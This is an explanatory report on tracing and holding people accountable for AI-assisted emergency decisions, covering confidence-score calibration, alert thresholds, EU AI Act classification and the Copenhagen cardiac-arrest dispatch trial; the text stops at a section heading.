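# Confidence Scores, Logs, Incident Reports and Recorded Reasons as Accountability Tools for Emergency AI

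## What it takes to trace an AI-assisted emergency decision

Emergency services use artificial intelligence (AI) and other automated software to sort incoming calls, detect disasters and warn the public. If a decision made with these tools turns out badly, a supervisor, coroner or court may have to find out how it was made, often months later. To do that, they need a decision trace, which reconstructs a single decision from the incoming signal to the outcome, using whatever records exist.

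Four kinds of record can help trace an AI-assisted emergency decision. A confidence score is a number a model attaches to an output to indicate how likely it is to be right. An event log is a time-stamped record of the events someone chose to record, whether or not anything went wrong. Staff or companies file incident reports after a harmful event or a near miss, which could have caused harm but didn't. Written reasons explain why someone made a decision, and are ideally recorded at the time.

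### Where emergency services use such software

In call triage, the sorting of calls by urgency, software may transcribe the caller's speech, check the words for signs of a life-threatening condition, or rank the waiting calls. Disaster detection systems monitor weather, ground movement or social media for early signs of a flood, fire or earthquake. Public warning systems send messages to phones, sirens and broadcasters, and some do so automatically once a measurement crosses a limit.

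In the most recent US survey of uptake, which covered 740 emergency communications professionals, 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to *Survey*, a news item by Carey (2026) published on the trade site EMS1 on 3 December. That figure includes centres that are still considering a purchase, so the share with AI in live use must be lower, perhaps much lower. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human staff. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts, for example, plans to use AI for non-emergency calls and multilingual support, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

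Much emergency software uses no machine learning, which affects how an investigator can trace its decisions. A fixed-rule program follows instructions that people wrote, such as assigning the highest priority if the call-taker ticks "unconscious" and "not breathing normally". Anyone with access can read the rule, confirm that it applied and argue about whether it was a good one. A learned model has no such rule to read, because engineers fit it to past calls by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. To find out why it gave one call a high score, an investigator can run the recording through it again, change a few words and see how the score differs, but only if someone kept both the recording and the exact version of the model.

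### One call in seven stages

In a hypothetical case, a woman calls a control room at 03:12 and says that her husband has collapsed and is "snoring". He is in cardiac arrest, meaning his heart has stopped pumping blood, and the noise is gasping, which is easy to mistake for breathing. Software transcribes the call, and a learned model uses the text to estimate every few seconds how likely an arrest is. After 48 seconds the estimate reaches 0.74, which is above the centre's alert threshold of 0.70, so a warning banner appears on the call-taker's screen. The call-taker, still typing the address, codes the call as a faint, and an ambulance sets out at the second priority. Two minutes into the call, the woman says that her husband has turned blue. The call-taker raises the priority and talks her through chest compressions. The crew arrives after eleven minutes, and the man dies in hospital two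 days later.

| Stage | What an investigator would ask | Which aid might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | What did the caller say, and which words reached the model? | Event log, together with the call recording |
| Model output | What did the model estimate, at what moment, and in which version? | Confidence score, if the event log kept it |
| Alert threshold | Which score triggered an alert that night, and who had chosen it? | Event log for the setting, written reasons for the choice |
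| Screen display | What appeared on the screen, and for how long? | Event log, if it covers the screen |
| Human decision | Did the call-taker notice the banner, and why did a faint seem likelier? | Written reasons, or an incident report |
| Action | What did the service send, and when? | Event log of the dispatch software |
| Outcome | What was wrong with the man, and did the delay matter? | Incident report, or hospital records matched to the call |

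A fault can occur at one stage while every later stage works as designed. Suppose the transcription software had turned "he's not waking up" into "he's now waking up". The model would then have scored the wrong words, and an investigator would need the audio to find the mistake, because a log with only the transcript would not show it.

The score also moved during the call. Say it stood at 0.41 after twenty seconds. A single stored figure without its time would leave open whether the warning came early enough to be useful. (Whether 0.74 really means about three chances in four depends on the model's calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed frequency.)

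Someone chose the 0.70 threshold in force at 03:12 months earlier, perhaps at the provider (the organisation that supplies the system) or at the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The reasons may survive only in a contract or an old email. With a threshold of 0.75, no banner would have appeared, and a centre that stored only its alerts would have had no record that the score nearly reached the threshold.

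Little evidence connects what the screen showed to what the call-taker decided. Software can log that it sent the banner, and carefully designed software will also log that the banner stayed visible for nine seconds before another window covered it. Neither log can show that the call-taker read it. The investigator has to rely on the call-taker's own account for that, and if the call-taker gave it after the man's death, they already knew how the call ended. A reason typed during the call would be better evidence, but the call-taker was busy with an address.

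The dispatch is easier to reconstruct because the software normally records the times. In this call, the software was a fixed-rule program that assigned the code for a faint second priority, as designed. The outcome is harder to reconstruct because the hospital holds the diagnosis and someone has to match it to the call, a step known as outcome linkage. Even then, the file cannot show whether chest compressions a minute earlier would have saved the man, because that requires a medical judgement about something that never happened.

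In this story, no component malfunctioned apart from the supposed slip in transcription. An error log could well be empty, because it holds only the events that the software or a person recognised as errors. An incident report will exist only if someone thought the case was worth reporting, and a death on a ward two days later may not prompt anybody to look back at the call.

### Misses and false alarms

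It would be easy to conclude that the call-taker should have trusted the banner. Whether that is fair depends on how often such banners are right. Suppose that the centre takes 10,000 calls, that 100 of them concern a cardiac arrest, and that a threshold of 0.70 gives these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Something else | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
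| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of calls with an arrest that produce an alert, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are misses. Specificity is the share of calls without an arrest that produce no alert, here 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%. The other 198 are false alarms.

Only 80 of the 278 alerts are correct, even though the system's specificity is 98%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore about 29%. Arrests are so rare that the 2% of other calls flagged wrongly outnumber the 80% of arrests flagged correctly. If arrests made up 5% of calls and the model performed exactly as before, 400 alerts would be right and 190 wrong, and the positive predictive value would rise to about 68%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The system in the table is right on 97.8% of calls, while a program that never raised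 an alert would be right on 99% but would miss every arrest.

Lowering the threshold reduces missed arrests but increases false alarms. Suppose that at 0.50 sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 95%. The centre then catches ten more arrests but raises 297 more false alarms, and the positive predictive value drops to about 15%. The right balance is a matter of judgement and depends on how much harm a missed arrest does, how much harm a needless top-priority dispatch does, and how people's attention changes when most warnings are false.

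Given the figures in the table, a call-taker who hesitates over an alert is responding to experience, and one ignored alert is weak evidence of carelessness. To calculate sensitivity, a centre has to search the records of the 9,722 calls without an alert to find the 20 arrests among them. A centre that follows up only its alerts can calculate the positive predictive value but not how many patients the model missed.

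### Evidence and accountability

Even a complete trace of the 03:12 call would not hold anyone to account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from a fine or a prosecution to a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only publish findings still counts as a forum if others may act on them. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information.

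The imagined call involves several such relationships. The call-taker answers to a supervisor, the ambulance service may answer to a coroner or a court, and the software company answers to its customer. Bovens's actors are individuals and organisations, so the model is not accountable to anyone, and a score of 0.74 is evidence about the conduct of the people who built the model, bought it, set its threshold or worked with it.

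Tracing gives a forum only part of the information it needs to hold someone to account. A log can establish that the threshold was 0.70, but someone still has to defend that choice as reasonable, given the misses and false alarms that came with it, and someone else has to be able to reject the defence. A control room could also publish all its logs and never be questioned about them. Bovens makes a similar point about transparency, which can give a forum the information it needs but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

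Secrecy does more damage, because people cannot ask about a system they have never heard of. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A forum can also pass judgement with hardly any trace to go on, and blame will then probably fall on whoever was most visible. In the imagined call, that is the person at the desk rather than whoever picked the threshold.

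"Accountable" is also a word of praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this sense accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism. Conscientious staff who would gladly explain themselves have the virtue, but there is no mechanism unless a forum can call on them to explain.

### What European law classes as high-risk

Bovens's definition requires an obligation, and European Union law now contains one for AI in emergency services, though most of it does not yet apply. Annex III of the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(d) covers AI systems "intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", systems used to dispatch police, firefighters, medical aid and other first responders or to set priorities among dispatches, and emergency patient triage systems. High-risk systems remain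 legal, but their providers and deployers have duties that include record-keeping. The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026), entered into force six days before that date. According to its preamble, late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities had made the burden heavier than expected. The new date for stand-alone systems, which include those in point 5(d), is 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

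The Act's definition of an AI system covers more than learned models. It depends on whether the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs (European Union, 2024). The amended Article 10(6), as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also provides for high-risk systems developed without training models. A dispatch program is therefore not outside the law merely because it doesn't use machine learning.

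The scope of point 5(d) is still partly a matter of interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would include the model in the imagined call because it helps to classify a call by severity. This holds even though a human makes the decision, because the Commission looks at the system's intended purpose. A tool that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords falls outside the point, although transcription is among the tasks that the American respondents wanted AI to take on first, and a wrong word in a transcript can cause errors in every later step. However, the Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a transcriber built into a triage product would be included.

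For disasters, the Commission's draft draws the line between forecasting and dispatching. Point 5(d) does not cover software that only models how a wildfire may spread, but it does cover software that also triggers a dispatch or clearly recommends where to send crews, even if staff make the final decision. The Commission exempts an intermediate case, a tool that interprets weather data to help commanders position firefighters in advance, reasoning that the tool's work is preparatory and that human analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. A provider could reasonably struggle to tell a "clear recommendation" from "preparatory intelligence". Point 5(d) also does not mention public warnings, only calls, dispatch and triage, so a system that decides whether a whole city receives an evacuation order does not seem to be high-risk under that point alone.

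## What a confidence score means and how it is checked

A coroner needs to know how the software calculated the 0.74 from the 03:12 call, and what happened on past calls with similar scores, before reading that score as a 74% chance of cardiac arrest.

### Where scores come from

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Most classifiers first compute a raw number, or logit, for each category. A formula known as the softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

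$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for category $k$ and $p_k$ is the resulting score. If a call gets logits of 2 for cardiac arrest, 1 for a faint and 0 for a seizure, the scores are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The softmax makes the scores add up to 1, so they look like probabilities even when the model is badly trained.

Some software also reports a "confidence" that differs from the top score. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven decision models, which are language models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Ollama, the program that ran them, calculated confidence from those probabilities, and its formula changed between two versions. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the older version gives a confidence of 0.632 and the newer one 0.844. An investigator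 comparing two logged calls could mistake the effect of a software update for a real difference between the calls.

Agreement among several models is another source of scores. Engineers train the same kind of model several times from different random starting points (five is typical, according to Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*) and run all of them on each input. The mean of the $M$ outputs serves as the prediction, and the variance measures how far the models disagree:

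$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i-\mu)^2$$

Outputs of 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 have a mean of 0.70, and so do outputs of 0.30, 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. The standard deviation, $\sigma$, is about 0.01 for the first set and 0.29 for the second, so a log that recorded only the mean would not show this difference. Models that agree closely can still be wrong, since models trained on the same calls may make the same mistake.

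For a quantity such as a river level, the output may be a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. If a flood model gives many 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the level the river reached.

Finally, a language model will give a confidence figure if the prompt asks for one. It generates the figure as text, like the rest of its answer, and often picks a round number, as people do. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), chat models stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers to questions about life expectancy.

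### Checking calibration on 1,000 calls

A score is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the score $p$, a share $p$ turn out to be true:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{score}=p) = p$$

Here $Y=1$ means that the event really occurred. Nobody can check this on one call, because the caller's husband either was or was not in arrest. It takes a group of calls with known outcomes. Suppose a centre follows up 1,000 calls and finds the following:

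| Score for cardiac arrest | Calls | Actual arrests | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900 | 18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 80 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis against the observed share on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the lowest group lies on the diagonal and the other two fall below it, so the model is overconfident. The basic diagram doesn't show how many calls each point represents, so a point based on 20 calls looks as reliable as one based on 900.

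Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the calls:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|f_m - s_m|$$

where group $m$ has $n_m$ calls, an average score of $s_m$ and an observed share of $f_m$. For the table, this gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.014. An average error of 1.4 percentage points sounds excellent. Yet the calls scored 0.90, which are the likeliest to trigger a top-priority dispatch, are overconfident by 30 points. They make up 2% of the calls and so carry 2% of the weight. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe an alternative for high-risk uses, the maximum calibration error, which is simply the largest gap. For this centre it is 0.30.

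Real scores rarely fall into three neat groups, so analysts usually sort them into bands, often ten of equal width. The choice of bands affects the result, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low can cancel out within one band.

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between each score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for an arrest and 0 otherwise:

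$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

The squared errors add up to 17.64 for the calls scored 0.02, 13.60 for those scored 0.30 and 6.60 for those scored 0.90. Dividing the total of 37.84 by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.038, where lower is better. For a group with score $s$ and observed share $f$, the average penalty is $(s-f)^2 + f(1-f)$. The first term measures miscalibration. It is zero when the score equals the observed share, so honest probabilities lead to a better Brier score. The second term measures how unpredictable outcomes remain within the group. In this example miscalibration accounts for only 0.0026 of the 0.038, so the Brier score barely reflects the miscalibration among the calls scored 0.90.

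A well-calibrated model can also miss most of the patients. The 900 calls scored 0.02 are perfectly calibrated, yet they contain 18 arrests, more than the 12 in the group scored 0.90. A program could ignore what callers say and give every call a score of 0.046, the overall share of arrests. Its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.044, not much worse than the model's, but it could not distinguish one call from another. A centre therefore needs to know both calibration and sensitivity for the calls that matter most.

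### Correcting scores after training

Engineers can often improve calibration without retraining the model. The simplest method, temperature scaling, works as follows:

1. Set aside past calls that played no part in training and whose outcomes are known.
2. Run the model on them and keep the logits.
3. Divide every logit by a single number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax.
4. Choose the $T$ that gives the known outcomes the highest probability overall, then use it for all new calls.

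A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards the middle, and one below 1 pushes them towards the extremes. Dividing the logits by the temperature doesn't change their order, so the most likely category stays the same and accuracy doesn't change.

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular after finding that the large image and text classifiers of 2017 were mostly overconfident. It cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method still works on some current models. Delaunay tested a decision model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 300 synthetic triage notes, and temperature scaling cut its ECE from 10.8% to 1.5%. That model's original scores were too low.

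Temperature scaling would barely change the scores for the 1,000 calls. The best-fitting temperature for them is about 1.02, which moves the top score from 0.90 to 0.896. Lowering that score to the correct 0.60 would take a temperature of about 5.4, which would also raise the 900 low scores from 0.02 to 0.33. Platt scaling, a related method, multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. The second number would allow it to lower the top score to about 0.66. That is below an alert threshold of 0.70, so a centre that corrected its scores but kept the threshold would lose all 20 alerts, including the 12 correct ones.

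### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of repairing the score, it produces a list of categories, or a range of values, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a centre wants lists that contain the right category for at least 90% of calls:

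1. It reserves 500 past calls that the model did not see in training and whose true categories are known.
2. For each one, it subtracts the model's score for the true category from 1. The result is large when the model was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the 500 results and takes the 451st smallest, because 0.9 × 501 is 450.9, rounded up. Say that this cut-off is 0.80.
4. For a new call, it lists every category with a score of at least 1 − 0.80, or 0.20.

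The call with scores of 0.67 for an arrest, 0.24 for a faint and 0.09 for a seizure would produce the list "arrest, faint". The guarantee holds if the new call comes from the same source as the 500 old ones. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls within the lowest 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. This is true even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces long lists, which are of little use to a call-taker.

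For a river level, the centre would sort the sizes of past errors and extend the forecast by the chosen error in both directions.

The guarantee holds on average over all calls, so it can be met even when the lists are always wrong for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Lists that are always right for A and always wrong for B reach 90% coverage. The problem is worse for emergencies because they are rare. Of the 10,000 calls in the earlier example, 100 concerned a cardiac arrest. A 90% guarantee allows 1,000 wrong lists, so the system could leave cardiac arrest off the list for every one of those patients and still meet the guarantee.

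Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual case when predicting a numerical quantity, unless its intervals are infinitely long on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reviews proofs of this. Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. Using 99.5% intervals for everyone achieves this, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would amount to 0.5% of all cases and therefore at most 5% of that group. These intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. By the same arithmetic, extending this guarantee to groups as rare as one case in a thousand takes 99.995% intervals.

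A centre can do better for groups it names in advance, such as children or callers who need an interpreter, by calibrating on each separately. But each group then needs enough past cases, and for major disasters there may be hardly any. With fewer than 19 past events, a 95% conformal interval is infinite, because the rank of the error it uses is higher than the number of past errors. With exactly 19, the interval extends by the largest past error on each side of the prediction. Even then, the 95% is an average over the different sets of 19 events that could have occurred, and about one such set in ten would give a true coverage below 89%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases, and few places have records of that many major floods.

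### When conditions change

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both assume that new cases resemble those used for calibration, which is often untrue in a disaster. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the errors used for calibration have to be representative of the errors that will occur in use.

A change in how often an event occurs is enough to spoil calibration, even if the model works as well as before. Suppose that cardiac arrests normally make up 1% of calls, and that 30% of calls scored 0.30 are arrests. During a heatwave, arrests rise to 5% of calls, but arrests and other calls each sound the same as before. The odds of an arrest before anyone listens to the call rise from 1:99 to 5:95, a factor of about 5.2. The odds for a call scored 0.30 rise by the same factor, from 0.43 to 2.23, so the model still outputs 0.30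 when the probability of an arrest is now 69%.

The content of the inputs can change as well. Delaunay gave the decision models pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, then repeated the test with pairs designed to trip up models that merely match words. The ECE of one small model rose from 0.037 to 0.189, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 68%. Models with three billion parameters or more held up much better, with ECEs between 0.025 and 0.087 on the harder pairs. Temperature scaling brought the small model's ECE back to 0.037, but Delaunay fitted it on answered examples of the harder kind. A control room in the first hours of an unfamiliar disaster has no such examples. (Researchers in image recognition have worried about this for years, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) already included tests of temperature-scaled models on corrupted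 images.)

Miscalibration is hard even to detect when events are rare. If 12 of 20 calls scored 0.90 turn out to be cardiac arrests, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 36% to 81%. This excludes 90%, so the centre can conclude that the model is overconfident, though not by how much. If three of only five such calls were arrests, the observed share would still be 60%, but the interval would run from about 15% to 95%, and the centre could not rule out a perfectly calibrated model. For extreme events, it may have even fewer than five cases. Minor events are plentiful, but a good record on small earthquakes is weak evidence about performance on large ones. Google's phone-based warning system far underestimated the magnitude of the 2023 earthquake in Turkey.

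### Experiments with language models

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and put six sets of questions to 11 language models, the newest from 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap depended on difficulty. In the life-expectancy questions, a model had to guess the age at which a person would die and state the probability that the guess was close enough. When "close enough" meant within one year, the average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability according to US life tables was 9.6%. When it meant within 20 years, the models stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by much less than it should have. Overconfidence on hard questions is a problem for an emergency service, because it most needs low scores on hard calls.

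Calibration also differs widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on subjects such as arithmetic and spatial puzzles. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Flash-Lite was among the newer models in the test, so an upgrade can make calibration worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with three to nine billion parameters, small enough for a control room to run on its own computers, stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

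Instead of asking the model how confident it is, evaluators can read off the probability it assigned to its answer while generating it. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compares the two methods on 2,487 questions. Every model had a better Brier score with the generation probability, but the gain was tiny for the best one, GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10), and weaker models remained poorly calibrated either way. Evaluators can also ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* and found that even the strongest models they tested were overconfident.

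Triage is closer to the work of a dispatch centre. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at three levels of reasoning effort, 18 configurations in all, on 576 written patient cases. The models had to give the probability that each patient needed emergency care. They ranked patients very well. A randomly chosen emergency had a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency between 95% and almost 100% of the time. But most of the probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a clinician can't read one as the patient's actual chance of needing emergency care. A hospital can still use the ranking if it chooses its cut-off from local cases that clinicians have reviewed. The evidence on emergencies is also limited, because only 64 of the cases were emergencies. The case set contains 16 variants of each patient story, so these 64 appear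 to come from just four stories.

A harder test includes cases in which the right response is to ask for more information. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models at 135 points in 62 cases. At each point, the model could ask a question or recommend self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. ECE ranged from 0.133 to 0.317. A baseline that ignored the patient and always output the frequencies from an earlier set of cases had an ECE of only 0.009, much like the constant score on the 1,000 calls. The information was insufficient at 37 of the points, and Jev, a commercial decision model, recognised this at only three. When asked separately whether the information was sufficient, Jev identified 36 of the 37 but also wrongly judged the information insufficient at about 54 of the other 98. The models ran with reasoning off or at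 a minimum to keep responses fast, so these results may understate what they can do with more time.

Wording had a similar effect in Delaunay's triage test. When asked whether a patient required "immediate care", most models said yes both for patients who needed resuscitation and for many who were urgent but stable. When the question specified that only resuscitation counted, one model's accuracy rose from 71% to 97%. The test also produced a real case of the problem in the 1,000-call example. The smallest model, Laya, had by far the lowest ECE on the original question (0.025) because it answered "no" for 85% of patients, but it missed two-thirds of those who needed resuscitation.

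All three of these triage tests used written cases, which are clearer than what a frightened caller says on a bad line. In real records, calibration may also differ by urgency. *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models (NLP, LLM, JEPA)* (2025), which covers seven months of emergency-department triage, reports marked differences between urgency levels. A service that checks only the overall figure would miss these differences.

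### What a stored score proves

If the log is intact, a stored score proves what the model output at that moment. In the 03:12 call, a record of 0.74 after 48 seconds would show whether the system had raised the possibility of an arrest before the ambulance set out. To interpret the score, an investigator also needs to know the model version, the formula used to calculate it and the exact question. Other questions in the same request can also affect the answer. Asking one of Delaunay's models two questions together instead of separately changed 15% of its answers to one of them.

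The score does not show why the model produced it. Delaunay gives the example of a patient with a drooping face and slurred speech, for whom a model gave a 0.987 probability of needing immediate care. Deleting any single word changed that figure by less than 0.01, because the remaining signs of a stroke were enough to keep it high. A simple ranking of words by the effect of deleting them put "glasses" and "arrived" among the five most important. An investigator who relied on that ranking would get a false account of the decision.

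A confidence score also does not show that the input was correct. If a transcription error changes "not" to "now", a model can still give the wrong words a very high score. Delaunay found that spelling errors in a fifth of the longer content words lowered the models' accuracy by 3 to 11 points, but deliberately left words such as "not" unchanged, so the test did not measure the effect of this kind of error.

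Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova argue that confidence estimates could help providers meet the AI Act's duties on record-keeping and human oversight, since staff could log and review low-confidence outputs. Such a review would catch low-confidence mistakes but miss high-confidence ones, such as the eight false alarms among the calls scored 0.90.

A single bad outcome can't show that a score was wrong. If the scores are calibrated, about one in ten calls scored at 0.90 should turn out not to involve an arrest, and a provider could fairly say so at an inquest. If eight in twenty such calls involved no arrest, that would suggest the scores were too high. To tell whether 0.74 was a reasonable score at 03:12, the coroner would need linked outcomes for other calls that scored about 0.74.

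## What happens between a score and a dispatcher's decision

Most of the scores a model produces during a call stay below the alert threshold, so no one sees them. The person answering the phone sees either an alert or nothing.

### How a threshold turns scores into alerts

When a model recalculates its score every second, the score has many chances to cross the threshold during a call. In the 03:12 call, a threshold of 0.40 would have brought up the banner almost half a minute sooner, perhaps before the call-taker had concluded that the patient had fainted. The lower threshold would also have caused more false alarms in calls about real faints and seizures.

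In theory, a service can work out the right threshold from what is at stake. Let $B$ be the benefit of an alert when there is an arrest, and $H$ the harm of an alert when there isn't. If the probability of an arrest is $p$, an alert does more good than harm when $pB > (1-p)H$, which means when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If a correct alert does 30 times as much good as a false alert does harm, the alert threshold should be 1/31, or about 0.03. A threshold of 0.70 would make sense only if a false alert did more than twice as much harm as a correct alert did good, and an ambulance service would probably not defend that view.

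However, the formula assumes that the scores are calibrated. If they were, at least 70% of the alerts above 0.70 would be correct, but in the earlier example only 29% were. A threshold can therefore seem far too cautious by the formula and still produce mostly false alarms. To judge a threshold, an investigator needs the numbers of missed arrests and false alarms it led to.

### The Copenhagen trial

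Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, counted both in a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical services. Dispatchers there are nurses and paramedics who answer the calls and also send the ambulances. Software transcribed each call, and once a second a learned model calculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far.

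The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. When a call's score crossed a preset threshold, a random number generator assigned the call to one of two groups. In the intervention group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the control group, the software suppressed the alert but recorded when it would have appeared. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

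Copenhagen received 226,130 calls in that time, but the software processed only 169,049 of them because its servers couldn't handle the load and kept going down. The software flagged 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised the 5,242 that were eligible. They then excluded 4,588, mostly because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest. They also excluded repeat calls and calls where someone had already started resuscitation, among others. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

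| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher gave resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Average time to instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For recognition, the main outcome, P was .15. (The paper's table gives 93.7% for the intervention group, but 296 of 318 is 93.1%.) The counts give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1.6 to +6.8 percentage points, so the alerts may have had no effect, slightly reduced recognition or increased it by several points.

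The trial also had less room to find a benefit than its designers expected. They chose the sample size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. Across all 1,110 arrests among the processed calls, dispatchers recognised 77.5%. They did better in the trial because it included only arrests that the model had flagged, and these were apparently easier for people to recognise too. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), written jointly with members of the Copenhagen team, reports that the dispatchers and the model missed the same patients, though the model missed fewer.

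Nobody knows whether the alerts affected survival. The Copenhagen team told Zicari and colleagues that a trial of patient outcomes would have needed several centres or about eight years.

The Copenhagen trial's result was unusual for its time. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 39 randomised trials, and AI-assisted care beat usual care in 30 of them. Copenhagen's was the only one of the 39 in emergency medicine. Some later papers make its result sound more favourable than it was. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 93.1% and 90.5% and describes the trial as having "further validated" real-time support, without mentioning that the difference was not statistically significant.

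### Why four in five alerts were false

Measured against the cardiac arrest registry, the model beat the dispatchers on sensitivity (85.0% against 77.5%). Its specificity was 97.4%, which sounds high, but fewer than 18% of its alerts were correct. As in the imagined control room, the cause is the rarity of arrests:

1. Of 169,049 calls, 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest and 167,939 did not.
2. The model flagged 85.0% of the arrests, or about 944 calls.
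3. It also flagged 2.6% of the other calls, or about 4,366.
4. The positive predictive value is therefore 944 / (944 + 4,366), or 17.8%.

(These add up to 5,310 alerts, fewer than the 5,847 flagged calls, so the published percentages seem to rest on a slightly different set of calls.)

An alert is still very informative. Before anyone speaks, the chance that a call concerns an arrest is about 0.66%, and an alert raises that chance 27-fold. Specificity would have to reach about 99.4%, at the same sensitivity, for half the alerts to be correct. The dispatchers' specificity was 99.6%, and 55.8% of the arrests they suspected were real.

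### Whether it is unreasonable to ignore an alert

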